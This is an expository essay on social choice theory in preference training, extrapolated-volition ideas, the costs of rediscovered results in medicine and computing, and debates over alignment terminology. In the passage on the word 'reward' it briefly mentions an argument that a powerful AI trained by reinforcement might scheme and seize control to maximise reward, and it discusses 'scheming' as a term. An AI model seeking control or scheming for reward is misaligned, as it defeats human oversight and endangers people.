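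Someone also has to decide whose principles go into a constitution. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles, and included the majority's choices even where a minority strongly disagreed. *Social choice theory* is the study of how to turn individuals' preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers already make collective decisions when they train models on feedback from many people, but in a way that is hard to see and often flawed.

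One of their examples shows why the method matters. Suppose 23 people rank three answers from a chatbot:

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The *Borda count* gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under *instant runoff*, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares two answers at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). These preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, so the method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

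Developers who train a reward model in the standard way are using the Borda count, whether they know it or not. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

where r is an answer's reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted average always rises with the reward, so the rewards rank answers by their actual average win rates, which is the same ranking as the Borda count gives. In the example C gets the highest reward, since it wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, although a majority prefers B to C.

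Researchers have found this result repeatedly. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues connected it to the Borda count in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated that connection for language models in 2024. Most of this repetition happened before alignment researchers took an interest. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper, then reports a "slew of independent, concurrent papers" linking the two fields within a few months.

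### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive collective ranking.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
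- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem directly to training on human feedback, and concludes that a voting rule with the other properties must give all authority to one person. That is correct, but standard training doesn't have all the other properties. Rewards are numbers, so the ranking they produce is complete and transitive. In the ideal case, unanimity holds and there is no dictator. But independence fails. Without A, B would beat C by 13 to 10. With A on the list, C overtakes B, although nobody has changed their mind about B and C. The theorem therefore doesn't make preference training impossible, but it explains why the method must give up at least one of the properties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly calls such theorems "suggestive but not directly dispositive".

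The name "independence" can also lead to the jingle fallacy. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), it refers to an assumption about how people choose, whereas Arrow's condition is about how to combine their preferences. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the assumption about choices, the car and the red bus must stay equally likely, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In reality, the car would probably keep about half. Standard training makes this assumption but violates Arrow's condition, so a critic could truthfully say that it both assumes and violates independence.

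*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that elections also differ from RLHF in having a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters. A language model can produce endless answers, and evaluators see only a few, so a reward model has to generalise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, training can score an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. This can happen because the same weights have to serve all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous one wrong. No standard voting rule makes this mistake, so the older theory had not needed to deal with it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that makes fewer such errors than the standard method.

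Near-copies are a familiar problem in elections and a worse one for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B to the example, and people are evenly split between the two versions. B's average win rate is now 51.4% and C's is 50.7%, so B leads only because it appears twice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that a group of paraphrases counts roughly as one answer, but someone still has to define how similar two answers are.

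*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. One solution is to choose answers at random with carefully set probabilities. In the example, a system that gives A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11 will on average at least tie with any alternative in a majority comparison.

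*Nash learning from human feedback* is a recent training method in which a model competes against versions of itself. With one prompt, a finite set of answers and no penalty for changing the model, it aims at the solution that social choice theorists call a *maximal lottery*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes this connection. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn developed the idea. Others later rediscovered it as the "game theory method" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning. When annotators choose fairly consistently, the maximal lottery has about the smallest worst-case loss of welfare that any method can achieve using one comparison per person. The worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad.

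Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing the voting rule explicitly. A jury would rank the answers to each prompt, a rule chosen in advance would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. The rule should also discourage strategic feedback. Suppose three evaluators honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that this evaluator wanted. The median is 6 either way, so the first evaluator would gain nothing by lying if the rule used the median.

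### Extrapolated volition and ideal advisors

All these methods start from the preferences people express, which may rest on ignorance or error. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should instead act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will choose A, but in a sense wants box B.

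Philosophers had proposed similar accounts of what is good for a person. In Peter Railton's example (1986), a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are what is good for him. In an *ideal advisor theory* like this one, a person's good is what the advisor would want for the actual person rather than for himself, because an advisor who knows everything has different needs from someone who is still ignorant.

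Roderick Firth's *ideal observer theory* (1952) is related but concerns right and wrong. It defines a right act by the reaction of an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention an ancestor of this idea, Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", but use it for the ability to anticipate a community's judgement. Firth's observer could disagree with every existing community, for example if they all approved of slavery.

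Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared the two literatures in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). "Personal CEV" is the part of Yudkowsky's proposal that concerns one individual, and it closely matches Railton's account. But Railton was explaining what a person's good consists in, while Yudkowsky was proposing a procedure for finding out what an AI should do. Yudkowsky also required that different people's wishes agree, whereas Railton's theory deals with one person at a time. It is unclear how much of this philosophy Yudkowsky knew in 2004, so he may have renamed the idea or partly rediscovered it.

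The match matters because philosophers had already found serious problems with ideal advisors. David Sobel (1994) argued that no single point of view lets an advisor compare all the lives a person might lead. To know what it is like to have lived only in a closed religious community, for example, the advisor would have to lack the experience needed to judge other lives. Having the advisor experience one life at a time, with amnesia in between, only postpones the problem until the memories return. Sobel also suggested that a perfected advisor might regard an ordinary life as we regard life after severe brain damage, and wish the actual person dead. Connie Rosati (1995) added that an advisor able to appreciate every possible life might differ so much in personality from the original person that it is unclear why the advisor's wishes should have any authority over that person.

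Muehlhauser and Williamson thought that some versions of CEV might escape these objections, because a procedure for discovering values doesn't have to define value. They took up Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which delegates represent competing moral views. The delegates could be versions of one person with different experiences, so no single advisor would need to have lived every life. This is a reasonable answer to Sobel's problem of combining perspectives, but it makes working out what is good for one person a problem of social choice. The delegates need a voting rule, and their preferences could form the same cycle as A, B and C.

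Rosati's objection applies almost unchanged to CEV. Even if every delegate agreed, the actual person could ask why an AI should follow the delegates' wishes instead of her own. Sobel's worry about a contemptuous advisor also remains unless the procedure limits how far the delegates may differ from the person they represent. Ordinary preference training has a smaller version of this problem. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers who correct human feedback for bias are recovering people's "true" values, and whether developers could use the corrections to remove feedback they find inconvenient.

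## Reinvention in other sciences and what it cost

Bradley and Terry's rediscovery of Zermelo's equation for ranking players seems to have harmed nobody. Similar episodes occur in every science, and most accounts of them deal with who deserved credit rather than with any harm done. In a few cases, mainly in medicine, researchers have counted the consequences of ignoring earlier work.

### Drug trials after the answer was known

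Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during and after surgery. In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues pooled the results of 64 trials of it from 1987 to 2002, adding one trial at a time in order of publication. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the pooled odds ratio for needing a blood transfusion had settled at about 0.25. At that ratio, if half of all patients would need blood without the drug, one in five would need it with the drug. Surgeons published another 52 trials after the twelfth.

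Reports of new aprotinin trials cited little of the earlier evidence. *Aprotinin*, part of the Testing Treatments guide to medical research for the general public, says that the share of relevant earlier trials cited by a new report fell from a high of 33% to 10% among the most recent reports. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median trial. None cited either of two systematic reviews from the 1990s.

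The patients who went without aprotinin in those trials probably needed more transfusions. But Fergusson later led a trial that compared aprotinin with two cheaper drugs, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid. *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery* reports that 6.0% of the aprotinin patients died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% of those given tranexamic acid and 4.0% of those given aminocaproic acid. It concludes that the trend in deaths rules out aprotinin for such operations. Because the trial had no placebo group, it doesn't settle whether the earlier control patients were better or worse off, but it makes the harm to them much harder to estimate.

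The clearer loss was the research that surgeons could have done instead. The median trial had 64 patients. At the death rates above, that would mean about two deaths in one group and one in the other, too few to detect the difference. As late as 2005, *Are antifibrinolytic drugs equivalent in reducing blood loss and transfusion* (Carless, Moxey and colleagues) reported that nobody knew whether the cheaper drugs worked as well.

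The aprotinin trials were not unusual. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research in reports* (2011), by Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman, covers 1,523 trials from 227 published reviews, each of which combined at least four trials of the same treatment. Robinson and Goodman checked which earlier trials in the same review each trial's report cited. The median report cited 21% of them. Among reports of trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many existed.

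Robinson and Goodman caution that researchers may have read trials they didn't cite, or used them when planning their studies. The paper lists wasted money, wrong conclusions and needless risk to patients as possible consequences, but doesn't measure any of them.

Robinson later helped to measure how redundant trials affected patients. Statins lower cholesterol and protect people with heart disease, and in 2007 two Chinese guidelines strongly recommended them for such patients. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of redundant clinical trials from mainland China evaluating statins*, found 2,577 Chinese trials that had compared statins with a placebo or no treatment. They counted a trial as redundant if it was still recruiting a year or more after the guidelines came out. By that definition, 2,045 trials were redundant, and 101,486 patients in their control groups did not get statins.

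To estimate the harm, Jia and colleagues compared control patients with patients on statins within each trial. If 12 of 100 control patients had a heart attack or another serious event, and 7 of 100 patients on statins did, the trial had 5 extra events. The total was 3,470 extra events, including 559 deaths. When they allowed researchers five years to notice the guidelines instead of one, there were still 1,913 extra events and 275 deaths.

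These totals could be too low, because only 360 of the redundant trials reported serious events. They could also be too high. The 559 extra deaths are about 2.5 per 100 of the 22,380 control patients in those trials, whom researchers followed for less than four months on average. In the Scandinavian trial that established the benefits of statins in 1994, the drug took more than five years to prevent about 3.3 deaths per 100 patients. Some of the Chinese patients were more acutely ill, which may explain part of the difference. Jia and colleagues did not assess the trials' quality, and poorly conducted trials that exaggerated the benefit may explain some of the rest.

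Ignorance of earlier trials was only one cause. Jia and colleagues noticed, though they did not count, that few of the redundant trials cited earlier ones. They also blamed pressure on doctors to publish, and the ethics committees, funders and journal editors who let the trials through. A doctor who needs a publication may repeat a trial because its result is predictable, and a better literature search would not prevent that.

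### Tai's formula

The best-known reinvention in medicine did far less damage. In 1994, the nutrition researcher Mary Tai published a method in the journal *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a curve, such as a graph of blood sugar after a patient drinks glucose. It divides the area into strips with straight tops and adds them up. If y₁ and y₂ are readings taken at times t₁ and t₂, the strip between them has the area

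(t₂ − t₁) × (y₁ + y₂) / 2

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 5, 9, 8 and 6 units after 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The three strips under the lines joining these readings have areas of 210, 255 and 420, which add up to 885.

The method in Tai's paper is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Babylonian astronomers used it before 50 BCE, more than two thousand years before the paper. Neither the referees nor the editors noticed. Several readers wrote to the journal to object, one in a letter titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked out the method in 1981 during a session with her statistical adviser. Her colleagues had been calling it "Tai's formula" and wanted a publication to cite. By 2025 the paper had more than 500 citations.

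The formula gives correct answers, and some researchers evidently needed it, though people usually tell this story as a joke. Allison, Paultre and colleagues wrote in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* (1995) that recent articles suggested many investigators were unclear about such areas. Among other questions, they considered whether to subtract the patient's starting level first. In the example, this removes 5 × 120 = 600 and leaves 285, so the choice can easily matter more than the formula.

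Tai's readers missed the theory that goes with the method's old name, the trapezoidal rule. She had checked her results by counting squares on graph paper and treated the count as the true area, which the letter-writers criticised. She could have learned from a calculus textbook how large the rule's error can be, and that halving the time between readings cuts the error to about a quarter if the curve is smooth. No one has shown that this left any patient worse off.

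### Algorithms that waited for computers

In computing, people have published ideas decades before anyone made much use of them.

| Idea | Early version | Version that spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier transform | Gauss, about 1805 (printed 1866) | Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 160 years, or 99 from printing |
| Sparse error-correcting codes | Gallager, 1962 | MacKay and Neal, mid-1990s | over 30 years |
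| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | 16 years |

A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. Done directly, it takes about N² operations for N samples. The fast method splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results, which takes about N more operations. After s rounds of splitting, the total is roughly

N²/2ˢ + sN

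For 1,024 samples, the direct method needs about 1,050,000 operations. Three rounds of splitting reduce that to about 134,000, and ten rounds to about 11,000.

*The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (1987) is an account by James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM. The statistician John Tukey had described the idea to the physicist Richard Garwin, who brought it to Cooley in 1963 and kept telephoning until Cooley programmed it. Nobody seems to have asked whether the idea was new until a patent lawyer happened to attend a seminar. Cooley then called Tukey, who pointed him to several earlier papers. One of them, by I. J. Good, contained a closely related method. Yudkowsky would later cite Good's speculations about intelligent machines.

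More precedents turned up after Cooley and Tukey published. G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos had described the doubling method in 1942, for people with desk calculators. They gave the time as 10 minutes for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64, whereas with a method that takes N² steps it would have risen from 10 minutes to 640. They said only that one could apply the reduction "twice or three times" if desired, and few people working by hand would have wanted to go further. When L. H. Thomas, who had supervised Cooley's thesis, needed a large Fourier calculation in 1948, he found a book of methods in the library and generalised one of them.

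Thomas's trip to the library shows that a search could have succeeded. But the delay did little harm for most of the 160 years, because hardly anyone had long digital signals to analyse or a machine to analyse them with. Cooley estimated that by 1965 high-speed electronic computers had been in use for only about twelve years. Most of the avoidable loss was in those years, and nobody has estimated its size.

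Robert Gallager's codes have a similar history. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Gallager used many *parity checks*, each requiring a small group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. Suppose five bits arrive as 1, 0, ?, 1, ?, with question marks for the unreadable bits. A check on the first three bits shows that the third must be 1, and a check on the last three then shows that the fifth must be 0. Each repair can make another possible, so the decoder goes through the checks repeatedly.

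Doing this for thousands of bits was too much for the hardware of 1962, and engineers largely forgot the codes, although Michael Tanner extended them in 1981. In the mid-1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal found that such codes come very close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication, which Claude Shannon established in 1948. Niclas Wiberg reached similar results at about the same time. MacKay and Neal had devised a related family of codes, but they gave Gallager full credit and used his name for the older family. His codes are now part of Wi-Fi, satellite television and 5G. Electronics could probably have run the decoder some years before anyone returned to it, so the delay may have done some harm, but again there is no figure for it.

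*Backpropagation* is a method for calculating how to change each weight in a neural network. It starts from the error in the output and works back through the calculation, finding how much each step contributed. The alternative is to change one weight slightly at a time and rerun the network, which takes a million extra runs for a million weights. Working backwards finds the effect of every weight with about as much computation as a few runs.

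Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, where he used it to trace how rounding errors build up in a computation. Control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson had used closely related calculations around 1960. Paul Werbos proposed the method for training models in his 1974 thesis and later applied it to neural networks. In their 1986 paper, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had recently made the same discovery, but they did not mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. They added evidence that networks trained this way develop useful internal representations, which persuaded other researchers. The 16-year gap makes the neglect of Linnainmaa's thesis look worse than it was, because the thesis had nothing about neural networks.

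The *multiplicative weights* method has no single inventor to neglect. Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale (2012) showed that researchers in machine learning, optimization, game theory and computational geometry had all arrived at versions of it. The simplest version combines the advice of n forecasters:

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
2. Each day, predict whatever the forecasters with most of the weight predict.
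3. Halve the weight of every forecaster who was wrong.

Whenever the combined prediction is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M such mistakes it is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. A forecaster who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

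If the best of 16 forecasters is wrong 10 times, the method makes at most 33 mistakes, no matter how many days it runs.

Researchers in different fields proved much the same result with similar arguments. The proof takes only a paragraph, so repeating it wasted little time. Arora and colleagues were more interested in what researchers in each field could learn from the others' applications, and they thought the method should be a standard part of algorithms courses. Someone who knows that a scheduling problem and a betting problem have the same solution can use improvements to one in the other, and researchers in separate fields had less chance to do that.

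### Psychology's overlapping scales

Psychologists measure traits with *scales*, sets of statements that people rate as true or false of themselves. A new scale usually comes with a name for its *construct*, the trait or attitude it is supposed to measure. Some critics think many of these names are redundant, which would make them examples of the jangle fallacy, a term that itself comes from psychology. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives the example of "grit", which may be conscientiousness under another name.

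Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, looked for such cases automatically. They used a public collection of personality tests with 4,452 statements, 459 scales and 277 construct labels. They trained a language model further on 200,000 pairs of personality statements, then used it to turn each statement in the collection into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's statements to get one for the scale, and embedded the labels separately. Two scales with similar contents but dissimilar labels are a possible jangle fallacy, and two with similar labels but dissimilar contents are a possible jingle fallacy.

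The difficulty is deciding how similar two scales or labels must be to count as the same. Wulff and Mata reasoned that personality has at least five distinct constructs, since a well-known theory has five. If the scales were spread evenly over five constructs, about four fifths of all pairs would measure different things. The 459 scales form 105,111 pairs, so about 84,000 should count as distinct, which put the cut-off for scales at a similarity of 0.37. The same reasoning gave 0.25 for labels. But they thought there could be as many as 100 constructs, and then only about one pair in a hundred would match. They call their rule "arbitrary but principled" and acknowledge that the number of fallacies depends on it, although the proportion of jingle to jangle stays much the same.

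They also checked the embeddings against people's answers to five personality tests. The correlation between the predicted and actual correlations between scales averaged 0.63 for statements left out of the model's training and 0.92 for statements used in it. The model predicted only how strongly two scales are related, not whether the relation is positive or negative. That is good enough to list scales that may measure the same thing, but a psychologist would still have to give both scales to the same people and see whether one predicts anything that the other doesn't.

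*What are we really measuring?* argues that people may answer two statements alike because the statements are worded alike, so their answers partly reflect language rather than psychology. If so, the survey data and the embeddings could agree because both reflect the wording.

Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, objects that psychologists worry too much about duplicate names and too little about single names that cover several things. "Organizational culture", for instance, can refer to a company's values, its practices or how its staff perceive it. Merging constructs whenever their measures overlap could erase real distinctions. In research on commitment to an employer, emotional attachment and a sense of obligation correlate substantially, at about 0.63, but people can still feel obliged to stay in a job they dislike. Hartman recommends using embeddings only to suggest which constructs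 overlap.

The harm from this reinvention is plausible but unmeasured. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* says that unclear constructs have hindered cumulative knowledge. For example, someone who studies grit may never find decades of work on conscientiousness. But counts of overlapping scales don't measure how many studies researchers ran needlessly or how many mistakes they made as a result. Reinvention is at least easy to prevent. Authors and referees can enter the statements of a proposed scale into *The Semantic Scale Network*, an online tool, and see which existing scales resemble it.

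### Is rediscovery normal?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the usual pattern in science, and that it is the discoveries made only once that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, 179 of which had two discoverers. Merton thought that once a field has the necessary knowledge and an interest in the problem, someone will probably find the answer, and often several people will. He noted that other writers had repeatedly made this observation before him.

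The computing cases fit his view quite well. Several people found fast Fourier methods independently in the 1960s, and sparse codes and backpropagation were each rediscovered by more than one group within a couple of years. Carelessness alone would not produce such clusters. More likely, faster computers had made the ideas useful, and the people who needed them found it easier to work them out than to find an obscure paper. That doesn't excuse a failure to search, but it means a long gap between two discoveries is a poor measure of the loss.

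Merton's argument applies much less well to the aprotinin and statin trials. The later trials didn't depend on any new equipment or knowledge, and the earlier results were in journals that doctors could search. Repeating a settled trial may also withhold a treatment from hundreds of patients, whereas proving a theorem again wastes some of the mathematician's time and perhaps a referee's.

Of all these cases, only the statin study estimates the harm, and its estimate is uncertain. Fergusson's count of 52 later trials and Robinson and Goodman's citation rates measure how often researchers repeated or overlooked earlier work, not the consequences. Claims of harm in the cases of codes, algorithms and psychological scales are only assertions or reasonable guesses. The same is true of duplicated work in interpretability, where critics have pointed to overlapping papers but haven't estimated the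 time lost.

Any list like this one is also biased, because it can include only ideas that someone eventually rediscovered or traced to an earlier source. It misses old results that would be useful today but that nobody has looked for. Cooley suspected that there were more of these, and advised his colleagues to look occasionally through papers from before electronic computers, when calculation was so laborious that people had good reason to find shortcuts.

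## Arguments for and against a separate vocabulary

Some alignment researchers think their field has kept too closely to old names, though using the old name seems the safest policy if an unfamiliar one can hide an old result.

### Ngo's case against translation

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that the two fields had different *ontologies*, or sets of basic categories. He says machine-learning researchers used to assume that a system's goals came from its reward function, so they had no place for the idea of giving an AI instructions in ordinary language. They also had no place for *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Alignment researchers discussed both ideas early, and language models later made both hard to avoid.

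Ngo concludes that alignment researchers wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by translating their ideas for a machine-learning audience, and he counts one of his own papers as an example. He calls the pressure to engage with machine-learning concepts a "significant mistake" and would have preferred to shelter the ideas until they were stronger. He grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment writers more precise and better grounded in existing literature, which is most of what critics of reinvention ask for.

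The AI researcher Philip Agre had a similar worry much earlier. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his warning that a new method needs existing ones to work with, which may pull it back towards traditional ways of talking. But sheltering new ideas from outsiders also protects useless ones, and Agre saw how hard it is to tell a useless idea with a good story from a valuable one that looks like nothing new.

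Ngo's main example of a harmful translation is "goal misgeneralization". The prefix suggests that the agent missed a correct way to generalise, whereas Ngo thinks the problem is that "correct generalization" isn't well defined. He has a point about the data, since CoinRun's training levels were ambiguous. But Shah and colleagues measure the error against what the designers intended, not against the data. If "misgeneralization" is the wrong word, machine-learning researchers already had a suitable term, "underspecification".

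The translation also helped by connecting the problem with known remedies for shortcuts, some of which work on CoinRun. Ngo is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", a model's use of facts from its training that aren't in its prompt, because the machine-learning framing helped Owain Evans and others run experiments.

Ngo's argument also relies on terms that succeeded. He doesn't count the ones that led nowhere, which would be necessary to know whether coining terms early is a good policy. He does think that several current alignment terms, including "scheming" and "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe), are too vague or confused to think clearly with. One reader replied that, in their experience, researchers don't treat scheming as all-or-nothing.

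### "Moloch" as a teaching aid

A more modest defence of new names is that they teach old ideas better. One participant made this argument in Arepo's thread about "Moloch", the nickname for coordination failures that Scott Alexander popularised in a 2014 essay. The participant granted that the core idea is almost trivial: a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own, needn't be the best outcome for everyone. But they argued that calling this Moloch shows the same problem from a different and perhaps more instructive angle.

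People in the thread matched the name to different older ideas. One suggested an arms race for relative position, and another a game with several equilibria in which the players are stuck in a bad one. These two problems can call for different remedies. Suppose two fishing crews each decide whether to spare the young fish. Each crew earns 3 if both spare them and 2 if neither does. If only one crew spares them, that crew earns 0.

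- If a crew that takes the young fish alone earns 2, there are two equilibria. Once both crews spare the fish, neither gains by stopping, so each only needs to trust that the other will do the same.
- If a crew that takes them alone earns 4, taking them is always better for that crew. A promise is no longer enough, and someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 1.

"Moloch" covers both cases. A student who knows only that term can recognise the problem but not choose a remedy, and may not know which textbook chapter to read.

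The same participant said that community jargon is so catchy that the academic term is often hard to remember, even for ideas first learned elsewhere. If that is common, vivid names are memorable, but they also make people forget the terms that would lead them to the literature. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that vivid names help students learn the idea better. A more formal name wouldn't necessarily make the literature easier to find either. Stuart Armstrong once considered studying Moloch under the more respectable title "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors", a phrase economists would not have searched for.

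### Names that suggest too much

People have criticized AI terminology for fifty years. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised researchers to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understands anything. He also suggested naming code for what it actually does, as in NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. He expected that people in other fields had equally bad faults.

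Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has made this criticism of his own field, and one of his main examples is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is only a number used to adjust the system during training, but in everyday English it is something one wants. A reader who takes the technical term in its everyday sense may conclude, without further argument, that a trained system will want reward and scheme to get more of it.

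Turner's readers disagreed about how much damage suggestive terms such as "reward" do. They discussed Ajeya Cotra's argument that a powerful AI trained by reinforcement might seize control because that would maximise its reward. One reader said that the argument would survive if "reward" were replaced throughout by "the thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals. Substituting a neutral description is a good way to test any suggestive term, because it shows which steps still follow. Another reader objected to policing words before anyone has shown a faulty step, since a person who says "expectation" usually means only a weighted average.

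Turner's criticism applies to established terms as well as new ones, so it is not really an argument for older vocabulary. His list of misleading words includes alignment coinages such as "mesa objective", but also "agent", "value function", "training" and "learning", which are all standard in machine learning. An alignment researcher who dropped every coinage would still use half the list. McDermott's own suggestion, G0034, is also a coinage, with no earlier history.

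*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes similar problems. It criticises suggestive new terms, "suitcase words" that hold several meanings at once, and established terms that researchers overload with a second technical meaning. "Deconvolution", for example, properly means reversing a convolution, as when one removes a known blur from a photograph, but deep-learning researchers used it for a different operation, the transpose convolution. Reusing the old word caused the jingle fallacy, which a new word would have prevented. The paper's ideal is to avoid both misleading connotations and collisions with other definitions. An author who always prefers the old name can avoid misleading connotations and still cause a collision.

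The word "alignment" has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes three conceptions of it, notes that there are others, and recommends that authors state which artifact they want to align and by what measure. Doing so would make duplicated ideas easier to spot, whatever terms the field uses.

### Do readers reward a fresh start?

Some people on the forums blame incentives more than vocabulary for the reinvention of ideas. One LessWrong commenter wrote that people there prefer to reinvent ideas and build their own formalisms because it is more fun and earns more *karma*, the points that readers award to posts. University researchers, by contrast, have to build on earlier work to get published. The commenter believed that alignment researchers would have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the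 work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

The complaint about karma is plausible and easy to check, since the scores are public, but the commenter gave no count, and the figure of several years is a guess. The contrast with universities is exaggerated, since published reports of medical trials often cited few of the relevant earlier trials. Lipton and Steinhardt also saw bad incentives in machine learning, which had grown quickly, was short of experienced reviewers, and gave authors reasons to chase attention. If the incentives are the cause, a new name is often only a by-product of someone's decision to start again.

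### How separate are the communities?

The arguments on both sides assume that alignment researchers are cut off from others, and a few studies have tried to measure how true this is. Kirchner and colleagues, in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 research preprints. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints, with no sharp break between them. They also trained a program to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite. Given one paper of each kind, it would pick out the alignment paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

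In 2022, alignment papers were recognisable but far from having a separate vocabulary. However, the comparison can't show whether alignment researchers neglected relevant work in other fields, because the other group contains only papers they had cited.

A much larger study examines a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered the papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then with a language model. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, papers that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and 609 papers as mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at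 least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

Some of that figure comes from the method. Authors are labelled by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Under the strictest labels, a "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author could never have worked together, because their joint paper's keywords would count for both. The calculation must have used a looser rule, since 16.9% of collaborations crossed the divide, but the same bias would remain. Suppose every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and two people have each written two papers, one of them together. If an author with one paper of each kind is assigned to a side at random, the two will land on the same side 62.5% of the time, even though neither chose a collaborator by subject. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which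 they had shuffled the labels among authors. Shuffling removes the link between co-authors' labels that comes from their shared papers, so the comparison can't correct for this bias.

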